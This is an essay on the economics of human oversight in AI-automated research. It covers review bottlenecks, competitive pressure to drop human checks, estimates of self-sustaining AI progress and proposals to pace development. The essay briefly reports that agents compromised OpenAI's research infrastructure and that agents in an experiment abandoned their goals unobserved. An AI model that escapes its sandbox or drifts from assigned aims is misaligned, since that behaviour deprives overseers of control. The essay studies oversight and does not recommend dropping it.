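The comparison assumes that the rival's machines choose and check as well as people do. They could do much worse and the rival would still produce more. With execution a hundred times faster, the rival keeps pace if one in eight of its projects is as good as the other laboratory's and the rest are worthless. But it has also dropped human review, so a machine has to pick out the one good result from the seven bad ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison that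 suggests the temptation to drop the human step is growing. In April 2026, Claude's decisions about AI research beat those of human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning decisions were, and Anthropic was assessing its own model.

### Four ways to keep the machines busy

The simplest remedy is a queue of approved questions, so that the machines can start the next one as soon as they finish the last. This works as long as a scientist approves questions faster than the machines finish them. At ten times the old speed, the machines take 9.2 days per question and she takes eight to choose it and review the answer, so she keeps ahead. At 100 times, they take 0.92 days and she falls behind. Choosing a stock of 100 questions would take her 300 days, and the machines would finish them in 92 days, or nine if they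 were ten times faster still.

Questions in a queue also go stale. Suppose each finished project has a 5% chance of making any given question in the queue pointless, perhaps by answering it. In a queue of 20, only about 13 would still be worth asking when their turn came. The researcher can prune the queue as results arrive, but that takes up some of the time the queue was meant to save.

A laboratory could instead ask larger questions, as in Gustafson's law. To keep the machines working 90% of the time at a hundredfold speed, eight days of human work would have to start 72 days of machine work, 78 times the original execution. The laboratory would then be only 11% slower than a rival answering the same question, provided that review still took five days. But people would give up control over what happens during the run. Left alone for six days, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment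 abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. In a 72-day run, people might not notice such a choice for months.

More people could choose questions in parallel. At a hundredfold speed, the rival finishes 250 projects a year, and matching it takes 2,000 days of human work, or eight people working full time. At a thousandfold speed, it takes 80 people. At $2,000 a day, they would cost $40 million a year, which a large company could afford. But few narrow fields have 80 people with the right expertise, and they would need time to keep track of each other's choices. Each project would also still take about eight days, so adding people doesn't help when each question depends on the previous answer.

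The last remedy is to review a sample. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, consider this inevitable because machine output grows with investment, while the supply of expert reviewers is limited by human time and learning. They expect reviewers to sample the work and leave much of the rest to automated tests. If the scientist reviews one result in five, review averages one day per project, and with execution a hundred times faster, the laboratory is 4.9 times slower than its rival instead of 8.9. If she reviews nothing, it is still 3.9 times slower, because choosing the question takes three days. Sampling also lets errors through. If one result in ten is wrong and she catches every error in the fifth she reviews, about 8% of the results the laboratory accepts will be wrong.

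These measures work better together. If the laboratory makes its question ten times larger and reviews one result in five, the project takes 13.2 days when execution is a hundred times faster, about 1.4 times as long as the 9.2 days a rival needs for the same work. If execution then gets another ten times faster and the laboratory changes nothing, its project takes 5.3 times as long as the rival's. To keep that ratio down, the laboratory would have to keep enlarging its questions or hiring people for as long as execution kept getting faster.

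### Where the computers went

Machines that are waiting for people also don't have to sit idle, if the laboratory has other work for them. Figures that OpenAI published in September give a rough idea of how much work can move in this way. On 7 August, the company moved work on its Astra model into more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

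Together these figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in this group, and that the total fell by only about 2%. According to anecdotal reports inside the company, researchers found other uses for the computers they could no longer use for restricted work.

The same could happen in the invented project. When execution is a hundred times faster, the rival completes about nine projects in the 8.9 days that the laboratory with people needs for one. If that laboratory fills its eight days of waiting with eight other projects, each worth half as much as the main one, it produces the equivalent of five projects. The rival's output is then 1.8 times the laboratory's instead of 8.9 times.

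Someone or something still has to choose the other eight projects. If a person approved them earlier, they come from the queue, and its limits apply. If machines chose them, the laboratory has quietly dropped the human step for eight of its nine projects.

OpenAI's week is an imperfect guide in other ways too. Security rules held the Astra work back, and people were free to redirect the computers. The figures count chips in use and don't show how valuable the replacement work was. A broader restriction in July was harder to work around. After agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with significant restrictions. Computing for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams rearranged their work. A lack of human decisions might resemble July more than August, because it could affect every project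 at once.

### Would competitors really drop the human step?

Drexler, using the example of military planning, expects competition to leave strategic decisions with people, who choose from options that machines prepare. He contrasts these decisions with missile defence and high-speed trading, where whoever decides more slowly may lose, so rivals hand control to machines. In strategy, the quality of a decision matters more than its speed, and a person in a hurry can quickly pick an option from the list. A strategy can also include instructions for fast reactions, as American nuclear strategy does, even though people have spent decades planning and revising it. Drexler concludes that senior people would gain little by giving up such decisions and would risk outcomes they didn't want.

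This assumes that strategic decisions are few and that each one covers a long stretch of work. In the invented project, choosing a question leads to 92 days of execution at the old speed, but only about three-quarters of an hour at a thousand times that speed. By Drexler's own test, choosing the next project has then become a tactical decision. People could still choose the field or research programme and leave the individual projects to machines.

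Drexler also assumes that the options on the list are good. But he warns that competition between AI developers may favour systems whose advice is appealing but harmful, much as news stories that compete for attention are often false. A scientist who picks by instinct from a list of appealing but harmful options has little control over the research.

Catalini and colleagues argue that competition rewards dropping human checks. Their model compares two costs for each task. In its simplest form, the cost of having a machine do task i is i/K, where harder tasks have a higher i and K is the scale of computing. The cost of having a person verify the result is

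c = w × t/S

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time before the truth about the result comes out, and S is her accumulated experience. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show. Firms automate a task when the machine costs less than the wage, and they can afford to verify it when c is below what they are willing to spend on checking. More computing power makes more tasks worth automating but does nothing to reduce t or raise S.

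Automation may raise the cost of verification, because people gain experience partly by doing the routine work that machines take over. In the model, experience settles at a level proportional to the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice. If machines take over half the routine work and nobody practises on simulations, experience eventually halves and the cost of verification doubles.

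As execution gets cheaper, a firm might be more tempted to skip human review because review becomes a larger share of the bill. If every day of the invented project costs $2,000, the original project costs $200,000, and dropping its five days of review saves 5%. If execution becomes 100 times cheaper, the project costs $17,840, and dropping the same five days saves 56%, although the review still costs $10,000.

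The firm's decision also depends on who pays for mistakes. Suppose one unreviewed result in ten is wrong, and each wrong result does $200,000 of damage to everyone who relies on it. Reviewing a result costs $10,000 and prevents an average of $20,000 of damage, so it is worth doing. But if the firm bears only a quarter of the damage, its expected loss is $5,000, and it saves money by skipping the review. Catalini and colleagues therefore want governments to make firms liable for such losses or require them to insure against them.

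Catalini and colleagues assume that firms escape most of the damage from unchecked work and that experts don't find a cheaper way to check it. They expect human checking to survive where failure is expensive for the firm, as in healthcare, finance and defence, and automation to be safe where answers are easy to verify, as with mathematical proofs. By this reasoning, laboratories are most likely to drop review in fields where errors take years to surface and the people who made them don't bear the losses. Much academic research fits that description, since scientists rarely compensate others for time lost to their mistakes. The paper presents a model but no measurements of research laboratories, so it is unknown how many would drop review.

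The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different human steps. Drexler's argument supports keeping people in the choice of goals, while the pressure that Catalini and colleagues describe falls mainly on review. They expect firms to end up with people stating the intent, machines doing the work, and a shrinking group of people checking the results and taking responsibility for them. In the invented project, the five days of review would then be at risk and the three days of problem-setting would remain. At a hundredfold speed, those three days would still make the laboratory 3.9 times slower than a rival with no people, so they would come under pressure too.

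Some human steps may disappear without anyone deciding to drop them. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours to help researchers fix failing experiments. Attendance has fallen this year as coding agents have taken over the troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding them. Few people would object to losing that step, but a scientist who approves a machine's proposals without reading them properly could drop out of the process just as gradually.

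### Whether a lead in AI research compounds

The gap matters most where finishing one project speeds up the next, as may happen when AI is used to improve AI. Suppose each project makes the tools for the next one 1% better. After a year with execution a hundred times faster, the laboratory that keeps the human step has finished 28 projects and its tools are 1.3 times as good, while the rival has finished 250 and its tools are 12 times as good. This example leaves out diminishing returns, which make each further improvement harder to find.

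Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate which effect is stronger. They ask whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimate three links in the loop:

- how much one more point on the index raises research productivity (x in the arithmetic below);
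- how much extra research raises algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that developers get from a given amount of computing power. They estimate that the two have grown in proportion, at about threefold a year each;
- how much algorithmic efficiency raises the index. They estimate 6.5 points for each unit of growth on a logarithmic scale, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points.

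If each extra point raises research productivity by a fraction x, it eventually leads to 6.5 times x further points. When x is above about 0.15, or 15%, that is more than one further point, so each gain produces a larger gain and progress accelerates on its own.

Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate of x. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain puts x at about 9% a point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make x lower still.

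This conclusion depends on the inputs, though. The paper lists an estimate by Anson Ho that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages of development. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year, since the share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to its own coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. That would raise the threshold again.

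The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each extra point is probably rising. In the informal polls that METR considered very weak evidence, Anthropic staff estimated a twelvefold gain from the newest internal model. If both surveys were right and the newer model scored fewer than about seven points more, the latest gains would already exceed the threshold. Two team members, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

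Keeping people in the process weakens the loop. Once execution is a hundred times faster, doubling its speed again makes the laboratory with people only 5% faster, because eight of its 8.92 days don't change. The rival becomes twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues say a shortage of human labour could break the loop if agents still can't do some parts of research, for instance because they lack taste. Shortages of computing power or data could also break it.

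Progress could also come in a spurt and then stall. If two parts of training a model use equal resources and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double until AI starts improving the other. A rival that dropped the human step could therefore gain a large lead for a while, without that lead growing forever.

### When the delay is the point

Some people want AI research to go more slowly, and for them the days people spend choosing and checking are a benefit because they leave more time to deal with the risks. According to Fortune, many safety experts fear that alignment, the work of making AI follow human intentions and values, would not keep pace with rapid gains in other abilities. Anthropic says AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. Cunningham and colleagues add that institutions such as regulators and courts might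 lag behind a sudden acceleration, and that one company or government could gain abilities far beyond everyone else's.

Executives at the leading companies have said similar things. OpenAI's chief scientist argues that no laboratory should keep scaling at maximum speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 467* reprints a statement signed by about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, so that society has "the option to buy time".

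A general slowdown would also delay useful work. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, helping to solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI. If safety research speeds up as much as everything else, slowing both may not make anyone safer. The case for delay is strongest if safety depends on things machines can't speed up, such as legislation or experience with earlier models.

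The usual objection to a laboratory slowing down alone is that the benefit disappears, because AI advances at the speed of whoever doesn't wait. The signatories concede much of this, saying that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls it a collective action problem. Catalini and colleagues describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, and conclude that "slowing down unilaterally is not an option".

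Their formula gives each country a score equal to its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. It leaves out safety, so pausing always lowers a country's score. A government that feared an accident in its own laboratories would value a pause more than the formula implies. Companies also sometimes slow down alone. After its July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, without any agreement among its rivals.

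A laboratory that is ahead can also wait for a while without falling behind. Suppose a careful laboratory that keeps people in charge leads by 125 working days, about half a year of its own progress. The table shows how long that lead would last against a rival that does not keep people in charge.

| Execution becomes | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 174 working days |
| 100 times faster | 16 working days |
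| 1,000 times faster | less than 2 working days |

If every project included the 30-day experiment, the lead would last more than 450 working days at any of these speeds. A leader could therefore keep people in the process for several months today before losing its lead, but for only a few weeks once machines were much faster, unless experiments or computing power also slowed its rivals.

An agreement among all the leading laboratories to accept the same delay could preserve the benefit, but a promise to keep people choosing the questions would be hard to check. A company could technically comply by having someone approve each machine proposal in ten seconds. Outsiders could more easily check a limit on something they can count, such as the computing power used in a training run. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that such a limit would have to cover all of a company's models, because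 work that stops on one model can quickly move to another.
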